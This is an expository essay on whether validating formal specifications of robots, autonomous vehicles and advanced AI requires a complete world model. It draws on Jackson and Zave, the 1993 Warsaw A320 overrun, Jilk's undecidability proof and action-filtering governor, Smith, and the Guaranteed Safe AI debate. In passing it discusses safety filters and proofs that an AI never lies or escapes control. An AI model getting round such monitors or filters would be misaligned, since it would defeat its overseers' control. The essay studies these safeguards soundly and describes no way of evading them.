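# Validating formal specifications of robots and autonomous vehicles: whether it takes a complete model of the world

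## What validating a specification means for a machine that acts in the world

A formal specification is a statement, in mathematics or logic, of what a machine must and must not do. Engineers write such statements for computer chips, aircraft controls and, more recently, robots and self-driving cars, because a computer can then help to prove that a design obeys them. But a car that provably obeys its rules may still hit someone, because the rules were wrong or because something happened on the street that their writers did not expect. Validation is meant to guard against that failure, and for a machine that moves among people it means predicting physical consequences, such as how far a car slides or where a child runs. David Jilk argued in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior* (2016) that this would take a complete and analytic physical model of the world. Both adjectives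 are technical terms here, as are most of the words around them.

### Requirements, specifications and domain assumptions

Much of the vocabulary comes from the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who developed it in the 1990s. They began by observing that customers' requirements are usually about the world around the machine rather than the machine itself. In her summary of their 1997 paper "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", Zave calls the environment "the only thing" where requirements are concerned.

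Suppose a small driverless shuttle runs on a level street, with a forward sensor, brakes and a motor too weak to push it past 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The residents want it never to hit a pedestrian. This is a requirement, a statement about the world that people want to be true. The shuttle's computer can't observe pedestrians directly. It only receives sensor readings and sends commands, so someone has to write a second statement in those terms. This could be a rule that whenever the sensor reports an object in the lane within 20 metres, the shuttle must begin full braking within half a second and keep braking until it has stopped. Such a rule is a specification, a formal statement of how the machine must behave at its boundary, in terms of what it senses and does.

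*Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) says that a specification may mention only what is visible to both the machine and its surroundings, may constrain only what the machine directly controls, and must be usable without knowledge of the future. For a zoo turnstile, the paper's example, "No one enters without paying" does not qualify as a specification, because the electronics register a coin and a push on the barrier but not the visitor's entry. For an autonomous shuttle, "No pedestrian is struck" does not qualify either, because a collision depends partly on the pedestrian, whom the shuttle does not control.

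Domain assumptions fill the gap. These are the statements about the world that must hold for the specification to imply the requirement. The shuttle needs at least four besides its top speed:

- the sensor reports everyone in the lane within 20 metres;
- full braking slows the shuttle by at least 5 metres per second, every second;
- nobody enters the lane less than 20 metres ahead of the moving shuttle;
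- nobody in the lane walks towards it faster than 1.5 metres per second.

The shuttle covers at most 5 metres during the half-second delay. Braking from speed v at deceleration a then takes v²/2a, which is 100/10, or 10 metres. Including the delay, the stop lasts at most 2.5 seconds, during which an approaching pedestrian covers at most 3.75 metres. These distances add up to 18.75 metres, so the shuttle stops with more than a metre to spare.

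The general form of this argument is

W, S ⊢ R

where W stands for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement, and the symbol ⊢ means that R follows from W and S by deduction. The letters vary. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E for the assumptions; Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, write D and call the whole thing the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

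Jackson insists on the symbol for deduction because an ordinary "if W and S, then R" might be true thanks to some fact about streets that nobody wrote down. In a deduction, the premises must include everything R depends on. For a machine in the open, the list of premises has no obvious end. Jackson writes that any general statement about the physical environment "may be subject to an unlimited number of exceptions and special cases".

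Zave and Jackson also sorted statements by grammatical mood, a scheme that students still learn from the University of Waterloo's *Terminology*. Requirements and specifications express wishes. Domain assumptions are supposed to state facts, things true without the machine or in spite of it. The third assumption about the shuttle, that nobody steps out less than 20 metres ahead, is worded as a fact but is really a wish, because people do step out closer than that, for example near schools.

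### Verification and validation

Verification means showing that the machine meets its specification. It concerns the program and the computer that runs it, and someone could do it without knowing anything about streets. Validation means showing that meeting the specification satisfies the requirement in the real world. This involves establishing whether W is true, whether R is what people want, and whether W and S together imply R.

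Whether W is true and whether R is what people want call for different kinds of evidence. Godfrey and colleagues separate proving things about a model, which is mathematics, from proving that the model is correct, which takes observation. Checking that W is true therefore takes observation. Checking that R is what people want requires asking them. The residents, for example, may object to a shuttle that brakes hard enough to throw standing passengers to the floor.

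Textbooks differ on whether the deduction is verification or validation. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, counts it as verification because a proof could settle it, without relying on anybody's opinion, once someone has written all three parts precisely enough. Godfrey and colleagues count it as validation. The second usage is handier for physical machines because the deduction is where predictions about skidding tyres and walking people enter the argument.

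When the deduction fails, Godfrey and colleagues suggest strengthening the specification, weakening the requirement, or strengthening the domain assumptions. In their railway example, the requirement is that a gate be down whenever a train is in the crossing, and the specification is to start lowering the gate when the train is 200 metres away. The proof goes through if one assumes that the gate takes 10 seconds to fall and that no train covers 200 metres in that time. These assumptions are easy to add to the proof, but someone still has to time the trains to check the second one.

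Carmakers explicitly strengthen W when they declare an operational design domain, the stated conditions (roads, speeds, weather) under which a vehicle is designed to drive itself. They may also add a runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a proof still hold. Suppose the shuttle has neither, and the street ices over so that full braking slows it by only 2 metres per second each second. Stopping now takes 30 metres. If a pedestrian was standing 20 metres ahead when braking became due, the shuttle hits them at about 6.3 metres per second, or 23 km/h, even though it has met its specification throughout.

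### The overrun at Warsaw, 1993

Something like this happened to a Lufthansa Airbus A320 on 14 September 1993. The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) describes the logic and the landing in detail.

An A320 slows on the runway using wheel brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. Reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and ground spoilers are panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the aircraft onto its wheels. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous if they deploy fully in flight, so the software kept them locked until the aircraft was on the ground. No sensor detects this directly, so the software inferred it from the load on the landing gear's shock-absorbing struts and the speed of the wheels. Spoilers would extend if each main strut carried at least 6,300 kilograms, or if the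 wheels on both main gears were turning at more than 72 knots (133 km/h). Reversers could deploy only if the strut condition was met. The crew could not override either lock.

The requirement here is no deployment in the air and prompt deployment after landing. The second part depends on the assumption that an aircraft which has landed will very soon either put its weight on both struts or spin up its wheels. This assumption looks safe, because the aircraft weighed almost 59 tonnes and the two struts together needed to carry only about a fifth of that.

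A storm front was crossing the airport. The crew had heard warnings of windshear, a sudden change of wind along the approach, and had added 20 knots to their speed, which Lufthansa's manual permitted if the runway was long enough. But the wind had turned, and at touchdown there was an 18-knot tailwind, above the limit of 10. The aircraft came in fast, with its wings still carrying much of its weight, and banked about three degrees to the right because the pilot was correcting for a crosswind. The right gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left strut did not register a landing until 1,525 metres, nine seconds later. In between, the pilot tried the wheel brakes and the crew set the reverser levers to full, but neither had any effect.

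Once the left strut had compressed, the spoilers opened fully within two seconds and the reversers reached full power within five. The wheel brakes, which had their own wheel-speed condition, took about four seconds. (The commission gives that condition as 72 knots in one place and as 80 per cent of a computed reference speed in another.) By then the tyres were aquaplaning, riding on a film of water instead of gripping the surface. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. Of the 70 people on board, one pilot and one passenger died.

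The commission found the aircraft serviceable, and its second-by-second table shows the spoilers and reversers deploying when the left strut met the written condition, so the software did what its specification required. The assumption about landed aircraft was false for nine seconds, during which the aircraft covered 755 metres of runway. If it had braked from first contact at the average deceleration it later achieved, 0.213 g, it would have stopped in roughly 1,830 metres, with 2,030 available. This is a rough estimate that assumes equally good braking was possible from first contact.

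The commission put the crew's decisions first among the causes, because going around for another attempt was "justified and still feasible". It named the braking logic as a design feature that had affected the crew's actions, and asked the manufacturer to study an emergency override. The Warsaw accident clearly involved a false domain assumption, but it is a poor example of an accident caused by software alone.

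The flight has become a standard classroom example, but the classroom versions leave out some detail. Easterbrook links it to a simplified rule under which reverse thrust depends on pulses from turning wheels. Godfrey and colleagues use the same rule for an unnamed aeroplane whose wheels slid on a wet runway instead of turning. Slides from a machine-learning course at Carnegie Mellon University apply the either-or condition to reverse thrust, but the commission gives it for the spoilers. In the commission's account, the reversers had no wheel-speed condition and could not deploy until there was weight on the landing gear. The spoilers had two ways of detecting a landing, and neither condition was met for nine seconds.

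The assumption left out the physics of an ordinary event, a fast, slightly banked touchdown on a wet runway. An engineer with a modest model of the landing gear could have found the delay if they had thought to try that combination, but nothing in W, S ⊢ R indicates that it should be tried.

### Models of the environment

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of the environment, E; and a property, Φ. The procedure outputs yes or no to whether S satisfies Φ in E. If the output is no, it usually includes a counterexample, which is a run in which S violates Φ.

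The letter S means different things in the two forms. In W, S ⊢ R it is the specification. In the second form it is a mathematical description of the machine, while Φ takes the place of the specification and E takes the place of W. The match is loose, because Φ may be a rule about signals at the machine's boundary or a statement about the street. Seshia and colleagues' driving example, keeping a minimum distance from every object while in motion, is closer to a statement about the street. With a property like that, a "yes" also establishes, within the model, that R follows from W and S, but it cannot establish that E is true.

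Engineers often write Φ in temporal logic, which adds to ordinary logic a few operators for time, such as G ("always"), F ("at some point from now on") and U ("until"). The shuttle's rule becomes

G ( near → F≤0.5 ( brake U stopped ) )

or, in words: at every moment, if the sensor reports something near, then within half a second the shuttle starts to brake and goes on braking until it has stopped. The requirement is shorter, G ¬struck, "it is always the case that nobody has been struck". The notation does not reveal that *near* is a signal inside the machine while *struck* is an event in the street. For that, each symbol needs a rule in ordinary language for recognising when it applies, which Jackson calls a designation. Jackson traces one contributory cause of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to the lack of one. An indicator for "valve shut" in fact showed whether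 current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve.

An environment model is a mathematical description of everything outside the machine that a proof or simulation takes into account. If the machine is the shuttle's computer, its environment includes the shuttle's brakes and tyres as well as the road and the people. The model used so far has only a position and a speed for the shuttle, a position for the pedestrian, a delay of at most 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of at least 5, and a limit on walking speed. Engineers can use such a model to compute a reachable set, which is the set of all states the system could be in after a given time. They can also compare the model with measurements. If the real system's behaviour stays within what the model allows, in some defined sense, they call this conformance.

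An over-approximation is a model that allows every behaviour possible in the real world, and usually more, so it can cover pedestrians even though nobody can predict what a given one will do. In one such model, anyone near the street can move in any direction, and change direction at any time, at up to 12.5 metres per second, slightly faster than the fastest sprinter on record. After t seconds the person may be anywhere in a circle of radius 12.5t metres. If the shuttle is safe against everything in that circle, it is safe against real pedestrians. The drawback is a loss of permissiveness, the amount of useful behaviour a safety rule still allows. In the 2.5 seconds the shuttle needs to stop, the circle grows to a radius of 31 metres, so the shuttle would have to brake for people in their front gardens. Capping the speed at 3 metres per second shrinks the radius to 7.5 metres, but the model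 is then no longer an over-approximation, because it excludes a running child. Seshia and colleagues expect over-approximations to produce so many false alarms in city traffic that verification becomes useless in practice.

The circle is also an example of a nondeterministic model, which gives a set of possible behaviours without assigning them probabilities. The pedestrian may step out or stay put, and a proof has to cover both cases. A probabilistic model says how likely each behaviour is. If one passer-by in 100,000 steps out too close for the shuttle to stop, and the shuttle passes 2,000 people a day, it will meet such a person about once every 50 days. That is more informative than "a collision is possible", and it allows a comparison with human drivers. But it depends on the figure of one in 100,000, which someone has to measure and which may change once people learn that the shuttle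 always brakes. A nondeterministic model doesn't need that figure, only limits that real behaviour never exceeds.

Jilk's claim treats "complete" and "analytic" as separate requirements for a model. A complete model includes everything that could affect whether the requirement is met. For the shuttle, that means ice, worn brake pads, low sun in the sensor, a parked van with a child behind it, and any relevant factors nobody has thought of. An analytic model is one whose consequences people can derive mathematically instead of only observing them in simulated runs. The expression v²/2a is analytic because it gives the braking distance for every speed up to 10 and every deceleration from 5 upwards. It is also very incomplete, since it accounts for ice only if someone lowers a. A detailed driving simulator is more complete, because it can include ice, glare, vans and children, but it is not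 analytic. A million simulated trips without a collision show only that those trips had none, and a new combination of ice and glare may still produce one.

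## The case that validation needs a complete model of the world

Researchers worried about general artificial intelligence, meaning a machine that could take on any task in any setting, had begun to write about "ensuring" or "proving" its safety. In *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, Jilk calls this "language of certainty" and argues that people should give it up. Most of the paper's mathematics concerns verification. The claim that validation needs a complete model of the world comes later, takes up a few paragraphs and has no proof.

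### Why no procedure can check every agent

Jilk describes an agent as something that works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action and then receives a perception. After n cycles its history is the string

y₁x₁y₂x₂ … yₙxₙ

where each y is an action and each x is the perception that followed it. The agent's policy is a map P : H → Y, from the set H of all possible histories to the set Y of actions, so it fixes what the agent does next in every situation. The rules are a set G of good histories within H. For the shuttle, the actions are commands to the motor and brakes, the perceptions are sensor readings, and G contains every history in which the shuttle brakes in time after a "near" reading. G is therefore a specification, in the form of an infinite list of permitted records.

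Jilk requires G to be non-trivial and viable. Non-trivial means that G contains some histories but not all. Viable means that the empty history is good and every good history has a good continuation, so an agent that has followed the rules can always keep following them. An agent passes verification if, from any good history, it always chooses an action that keeps the history in G.

Jilk proves that no program can correctly decide for every agent whether it passes. The proof constructs one policy that passes and one that fails, then applies Rice's theorem of 1953. Under that theorem, if some programs have a property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can sort all programs by that property.

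The shuttle illustrates why. It could be built to run any computer program Q in the background, a few steps per cycle, and to obey the braking rule while Q is running but ignore pedestrians once Q stops. This shuttle stays in G forever only if Q never stops. A universal checker of shuttles could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

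Jilk's proof has a gap that can be repaired. His definition of viability lets the good action depend on the perception that follows it, but an agent has to act first. Suppose G consists of the histories in which the agent correctly calls every coin toss in advance. G counts as viable because each result has a correct call. But no policy is guaranteed to stay in G, so a checker that always answered "no" would always be right. The theorem holds if viability requires an action that is good whatever perception follows, and if some program can find that action.

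Unlike the programs in Rice's theorem, robot programs run indefinitely and must respond within a fixed time. *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots* (Wiedermann and van Leeuwen, 2022) proves a version of the theorem for robots, using much the same trick as the shuttle with Q. It also proves that a tester who reads the program and then drives the robot around for a while can't always reach the right verdict, because the robot may misbehave only after the test ends.

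This rules out a single procedure for every program, but not proofs about particular agents, as Jilk concedes. By his standard, an agent that never outputs an action is easy to prove harmless. An engineer who wanted a proof about the shuttle would leave Q out. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen note that the question is decidable when finite-state machines can describe both the robot's behaviour and the rule, and they recommend designing systems to be correct from the start. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, draw the same lesson from Rice's theorem and propose building AI systems from operations already proved safe.

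The stronger reading still recurs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objects to popular summaries that took a similar theorem as proof that complex AI cannot be designed without unintended consequences. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) again applies Rice's theorem to general AI.

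Jilk's remaining objection to individual proofs is the labour they require. Developers would have to redo the proof after every change to the code, and the proof for a machine that learns would have to cover everything the machine might learn.

### A filter in front of the motors

Jilk himself suggests getting around both the theorem and the labour by placing a filter between the agent and its motors. He calls it a deontological governor, after the kind of ethics that judges actions by rules. The filter receives the history so far and the agent's next proposed action. If the action keeps the history in G, the filter lets it through; otherwise, it substitutes one that does. This doesn't require predicting what the agent will do in the long run. It only requires G to be decidable, meaning that some procedure can determine whether any given history belongs to G.

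Engineers could verify such a filter once, by hand, and keep it while the agent behind it learns or receives new code. They would have to revise G if the sensors or motors changed, because the same signals would then mean different things.

Wiedermann and van Leeuwen say that their results exclude "ethical governors" of this sort. That doesn't follow from the two theorems in their paper, which concern verdicts about a robot's entire future behaviour, because a filter checks one action at a time. If the shuttle with Q had a filter, the filter would start replacing the shuttle's bad commands when Q stopped.

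Agents that build other agents are a harder case, because G would have to separate actions that create well-behaved successors from actions that create bad ones, which is the same undecidable question. Jilk considers making every successor carry the same filter, which would restrict successors to the same kinds of inputs and outputs. This matters little for cars and delivery robots, since they don't design their replacements.

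### Working back from consequences

Even if the shuttle has a verified filter and never leaves G, someone still has to justify the choice of G. Jilk argues that the rules have to come from consequences, because people care about consequences. One can start from acceptable outcomes and work back to the actions that lead to them, or start from unacceptable outcomes and exclude the actions that lead to them. Both methods require a model of the world.

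He doubts that anyone will have a good enough model of the world. Physics and chemistry are incomplete, and even known laws allow only limited prediction, because of chaos and because some problems, such as the motion of three bodies attracting one another, have no general formula. Many of a machine's effects also depend on how people react, and models of psychology and society are far less successful than models of physics. He therefore concludes that validation needs a complete and analytic model. He also rejects designs that verify only a robot's high-level decisions, because these leave out what the robot physically does.

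None of this relies on Rice's theorem. Even if someone found a perfect way to check agents against G, it would still be an open question whether staying in G prevents collisions.

The weak step in Jilk's argument is from "a model" to "a complete model", because ruling out a bad outcome can take much less knowledge than predicting the actual one. Jilk writes as though choosing G meant predicting what each history leads to. But the shuttle proof used a few limits on speed and deceleration to show that the shuttle stops in time, without using tyre temperature or predicting where the shuttle or the pedestrian ends up.

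Jilk could answer that someone has to know the deceleration never falls below the minimum. Ice could reduce it, and so could causes that nobody has listed. To be certain that the list is complete, someone would have to know everything that affects braking, so validation would again need a complete model of the world. I think this is the best version of his argument, though he doesn't spell it out.

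The argument also concerns certainty. If we only need confidence that braking falls short less than once in 100,000 stops, measurements could support that without a theory of every way brakes can fail.

Jilk accepts much of this. He restricts his conclusions to general intelligence and to certainty, and grants that formal methods can be useful "in a narrow and regulated domain". He writes that even some confidence requires strong restrictions on what the agent can do and where. An operational design domain is one such restriction. A self-driving car in a city is an awkward case for him because it has a single task but performs it on streets where almost anything may turn up.

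He holds validation to a high standard, observing that nothing in the validation of microprocessors ensured that people would use them only to develop good AI. But chipmakers never had that requirement. To validate the requirement "no pedestrian is struck", a model has to include whatever affects collisions, which is a great deal but much less than everything people care about.

### Proofs stop at the model

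On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because Khrushchev was in New York at the time. In *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, Smith (1985) concludes that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm.

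Brian Cantwell Smith argues that programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that any system obeying the program will satisfy the specification. Because the proof compares two descriptions based on the same model, Smith would rather call the result "relative consistency". If the designers' model leaves out the moon, a missile-warning system can be proved correct and still raise a false alarm when the moon rises. A simulation has the same defect because it is built from the same model. Smith says that in practice people trust programs that have worked for a long time where they are needed, but nobody could test a missile defence system that way.

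He also shows how hard it is to write a complete specification, even for a refrigerator. Suppose a buyer orders one that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses at most 200 watts and holds half a cubic metre. The specification doesn't rule out a refrigerator that throws objects across the kitchen when the door opens. It is also too strict, because a good refrigerator will violate it if someone runs a toaster inside.

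Smith's more general claim is that models have to leave things out to be usable. A model of everything would therefore be useless as well as unattainable, but a model could still be complete in the narrower sense of omitting nothing relevant to the requirement. A hospital's blueprint, for example, can safely ignore the proteins in its wooden beams. It is hard to know beforehand which omissions are safe, and the designers at Thule got that wrong.

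Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, replies that an incomplete description can be true. "My jacket is red" is true even though it doesn't mention the pockets. He adds that if people could reach the world only through models, they could not tell whether a model fitted it. Since they sometimes can tell, they must be able to check some statements about the world directly.

This is a fair correction. "Full braking slows the shuttle by at least 5 metres per second, every second" leaves out nearly everything about the shuttle, but it is either true or false, and a test on a track can show that it is false. However, Ladkin's clearest examples of systems that people can prove correct are mathematical, such as a program for finding greatest common divisors. He agrees that there may be no precise way to establish that a drug dispenser or a missile-warning system does what its users intend.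 Robots and autonomous vehicles, which sense and move, have more in common with those systems than with a mathematical program.

### Threats too complex to model

The argument resurfaced when researchers proposed formal guarantees for much more powerful AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes combining a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification and a verifier that checks the AI against both. An earlier paper by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had raised the possibility of an AI that provably never lies, escapes or invents bioweapons. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) criticises both proposals.

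Much like Smith, Andrew Dickson starts from the point that proofs concern symbols and not physical things. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing computer's design was free of internal errors. The proof didn't cover the descent through the atmosphere, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributed about 20 per cent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, which leaves 80 per cent that such proofs can't address. The example is good evidence of what engineers do now, but it doesn't establish that they couldn't prove anything useful about a descent, given stated limits on wind and thrust.

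Dickson also argues that proving a DNA synthesiser can't produce a harmful virus would require simulating the virus in an entire human body over years, when researchers can barely simulate one very simple cell for minutes. In his view, even perfect laws of biology would be of little use without measurements of the body's starting state, which nobody can collect in enough detail. He expects AI to help with writing proofs well before it helps with modelling or measurement, so faster theorem-proving wouldn't solve these problems.

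Dickson had described supporters of the 2024 proposal as hoping for failure rates of 0 per cent. They answered that this was a stronger claim than theirs. Martinez Suñe calls the description inaccurate, because the safety specification can set a limit on the probability of harm. Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) likewise denies that the proposal, which she co-wrote, promises "100% safety".

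She also disputes the need for complete measurements. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 can be right without anyone knowing the exact temperature, now or later. For the virus, she suggests comparing each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no pairing lets the virus into a cell, it can't infect anyone. The test would wrongly reject some helpful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. In Omohundro's even simpler scheme, a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the synthesiser provably makes no others.

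The complaint is justified for the 2024 paper, but much less so for the earlier one, whose promise that an AI would never lie is as strong as Dickson says. The narrower schemes also leave part of the difficulty unsolved. A list of permitted sequences makes the proof about the synthesiser manageable, but the board has to know which sequences are safe, and no proof covers its judgement. Ammann's test assumes that a sequence does harm only by helping a virus enter cells, but Dickson had already mentioned that someone could insert the DNA directly with gene-editing tools.

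People still disagree about whether cautious models of this sort can be useful. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where researchers drafted the 2024 paper, dismissed the idea in a comment on Ammann's reply and asked for a demonstration project. Ammann limits the approach to fields that science understands well and that chaos doesn't dominate, and she considers it less suitable where the outcome depends on what individual people do. But she lists autonomous vehicles among its current or near-future uses, although whether a car hits someone often depends on what one person does.

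### Whether a specification can capture harm

Jilk assumes for the sake of argument that people agree on which outcomes are good. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, questions whether anyone could write such an agreement down. Robin Young treats the true meaning of a concept such as "harm" as a random variable O, and the AI's specification as another variable, I. The entropy H(O) measures the uncertainty about O in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears for someone who knows the specification. Young's theorem is that whenever H(O) is above zero,

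I(O; I) < H(O)

so every specification of an ambiguous concept misses part of its meaning.

Information theory alone gives only "less than or equal to". If O is the result of a fair coin toss and I is an accurate record of it, both sides equal one bit. Young cites the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a signal can't add information about its source, but this doesn't imply that any information must be lost. The strict inequality also requires that the specification never fully settles O, which Young assumes by describing the concept as external to the specification. This assumption may well be true of harm, but the formula only restates it, so the support for it has to come from philosophy.

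An incomplete specification is not necessarily dangerous. If a shuttle's specification counts every touch as harm, even a brushed sleeve, it captures very little of what people mean by "harm", but its mistakes are on the safe side. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) addresses the more useful question of how much information about the true objective an agent's reward function must contain to be safe. Its lower bound on that information depends on the required level of safety and on how reliably an agent could bring about a given outcome.

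Young also reports a proof that checking whether an AI has interpreted its instructions consistently is NP-complete, even in a simplified form. No known method quickly solves every case of an NP-complete problem. Many cases are easy, though, and designers have some choice about which ones they create, as they do with Rice's theorem.

Young's remedy is to build limits on speed, force and reach into the hardware, so that they hold whatever the software does. The shuttle's weak motor is such a limit. It works without a definition of harm, but someone still has to find out what happens to a person hit by a shuttle at 10 metres per second.

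## What a complete model would have to contain

The injury to a person hit at 10 metres per second is one of many things a complete model might have to include. How many depends on the requirement. Suppose the residents want more than a shuttle that never hits a pedestrian, and ask for one that never harms anyone. Jilk doesn't list what a model would need for that, but a list follows from what harm depends on:

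- laws of motion, which determine how one physical state develops into the next;
- the present state of everything relevant;
- the behaviour of people and of other machines;
- the machine's own sensors and actuators (the parts that move it), including wear;
- definitions that tie words such as "harm" and "kill" to physical states;
- a rule for what each action leaves unchanged.

The laws of physics and the present state of the world would in principle cover people and brakes too, since both consist of matter. But nobody can work out a pedestrian's next step from particle physics, so modellers need separate descriptions of how people and brakes behave.

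### Whether physics already has the laws

Dickson argued that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete sets of rules. Omohundro disagreed, at least about physics. He cited the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know the laws underlying everyday life. These laws, which Carroll calls the Core Theory, consist of the Standard Model of particle physics and Einstein's theory of gravity.

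The argument relies on the fact that an effective field theory specifies the range of energies where it applies. It describes nature within that range without the details of what happens at higher energies. If experiments confirm the theory throughout the range, it should keep working there, whatever physicists discover elsewhere. Experiments have tested the Core Theory up to about 100 billion electronvolts, whereas a chemical bond involves fewer than 10 electronvolts. Any undiscovered particle would therefore be too heavy to turn up in a street, or would interact too weakly with ordinary matter to make a difference there. Carroll doesn't claim that physics is nearly finished, or that anyone can do chemistry and biology with the Core Theory alone.

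Some critics doubt even this much, saying that nobody can compute what the Core Theory implies for most everyday phenomena, so nobody would notice a conflict. Their more damaging objection is to the steps from the Core Theory up to things like brakes. Engineers use different approximations for optical fibres, friction and semiconductors. They often choose them by measuring the thing itself, and then overbuild to cover what they can't model. Defenders answer that physicists know what each approximation leaves out, so anyone who doubts one can do a more exact calculation. Omohundro points to bridges, which last for centuries because engineers have equations, tables of material properties and a good idea of when these apply. But the tables come from testing steel and concrete, which rather supports the critics.

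The two sides settled on the freezing of water as a test case. A defender argued that simulating the Core Theory with unlimited computing power would give the right freezing point, while a critic argued that someone who knew the theory but had never seen ice could not in practice predict how water freezes.

Li, Yang and colleagues came close to running this test in *Assessment of First-Principles Methods in Modeling the Melting Properties of Water* (2025). They started from the quantum mechanics of electrons and atomic nuclei, the part of the Core Theory that matters for water. Its equations are too hard to solve exactly for water, so they used four versions of density functional theory, a common approximation for electrons, and a fifth method called MB-pol. Direct calculation would take too long, so they used machine-learning models trained to reproduce the results of each method, and simulated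 boxes of a few hundred molecules. Real ice melts at 0 °C, but the four density-functional models put the melting point at 30, 40, 49 and 57 °C, and MB-pol at −11 °C.

The four models also predicted one effect in the wrong direction. Light nuclei such as hydrogen's behave partly like waves, and in real water this lowers the melting point. The evidence is that ice made with tritium, a heavier form of hydrogen in which the effect is weaker, melts about 4.5 degrees higher. In the four models, the effect raised the melting point by 7 to 19 degrees. Melting is hard to compute because it depends on a small difference between large numbers. With MB-pol, the quantum correction to the energy was 385.20 thousandths of an electronvolt per molecule for ice and 384.44 for liquid water. An error of 0.2% in either figure could eliminate the difference.

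The machine-learning step added further errors. Li and colleagues compared four learned models, from different research groups, that all imitate the same version of density functional theory. The models predicted melting points ranging from −27 to 23 °C when the wave-like behaviour of nuclei was left out.

More exact methods do better, at least on density. *Towards Routine Condensed Phase Simulations with Delta-Learned Coupled Cluster Accuracy* (2025) reports simulations based on coupled-cluster theory, an approximation that takes more computation. The simulated water was densest at 280 kelvin, and real water is densest at 277. The errors therefore seem to come from the approximations and not from the laws, as Carroll would expect. But the critics would point out that researchers learned which approximations to trust by comparing them with real water. The critics' point matters more for validation,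 because a proof about the shuttle needs premises about brakes, and nobody can yet obtain those from the Core Theory without measuring brakes.

Faster computers might not close this gap. Adlam (2024) points out in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism* that deriving large-scale behaviour from small-scale laws takes extra assumptions about starting conditions, parameter values and how the terms of one level translate into those of another. These assumptions may be too complex for scientists to write down, even if the small-scale facts determine everything. Adlam also thinks the possibility that they don't is worth investigating. *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology* (2020) goes further, arguing that some large-scale phenomena cannot be deduced from the underlying laws at all, for example when the two levels have different symmetries.

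### The present state of a cell and a brain

A complete model would need a starting state as well as laws, because laws alone can't predict what will happen. Dickson cited a simulated bacterium and a map of a tiny piece of brain to show how far science is from measuring and simulating a human body. Both fields have advanced since then.

The bacterium, JCVI-syn3A, is about as simple as a living cell can be. Biologists stripped its genome down to 493 genes. Thornburg, Bianchi and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental behaviors emerge from simulations of a living minimal cell*, built a three-dimensional model of it with more than 7,200 chemical reactions and over 77,000 individual proteins. They used this model to simulate the first 20 minutes of life for eight cells. A less computationally demanding version, which treated the cell's contents as evenly mixed, covered the whole life cycle.

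Even for this cell, the data had gaps. The functions of 87 of its 452 protein-coding genes were unclear. Most of the reaction rates came from measurements on related organisms, and the team estimated the starting concentrations of small molecules mainly by scaling figures from *E. coli*, a much larger bacterium.

Four years later the same laboratory simulated the full cell cycle in three dimensions, including growth and division (Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues, 2026, *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*). According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides*, simulating the 105-minute cycle took six days on two graphics processors, about 80 times as long as the cell takes. On average the simulated cycles came within two minutes of the real length. The model averaged over the motion of individual molecules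 and didn't track atoms.

This result counts against the view that prediction needs a complete model, because the simulation got the timing nearly right even though it took numbers from elsewhere and did not represent individual atoms. However, the team had repeatedly adjusted it to fit experiments, so this was not a blind prediction. Simulating a human body is also still out of reach, since Dickson puts the number of cells in a body at 36 trillion, most of them far more complicated than this one.

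Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a cubic millimetre of brain that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy to reach the source of the seizures. The fragment contains about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, the connections between neurons, and the dataset takes up 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes). According to Scientific American's *A Cubic Millimeter of a Human Brain Has Been Mapped*, the fragment is one-millionth of a brain. At the same rate, a whole brain would need 1,400 exabytes (1.4 trillion gigabytes). Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds* gives a figure in the hundreds of exabytes.

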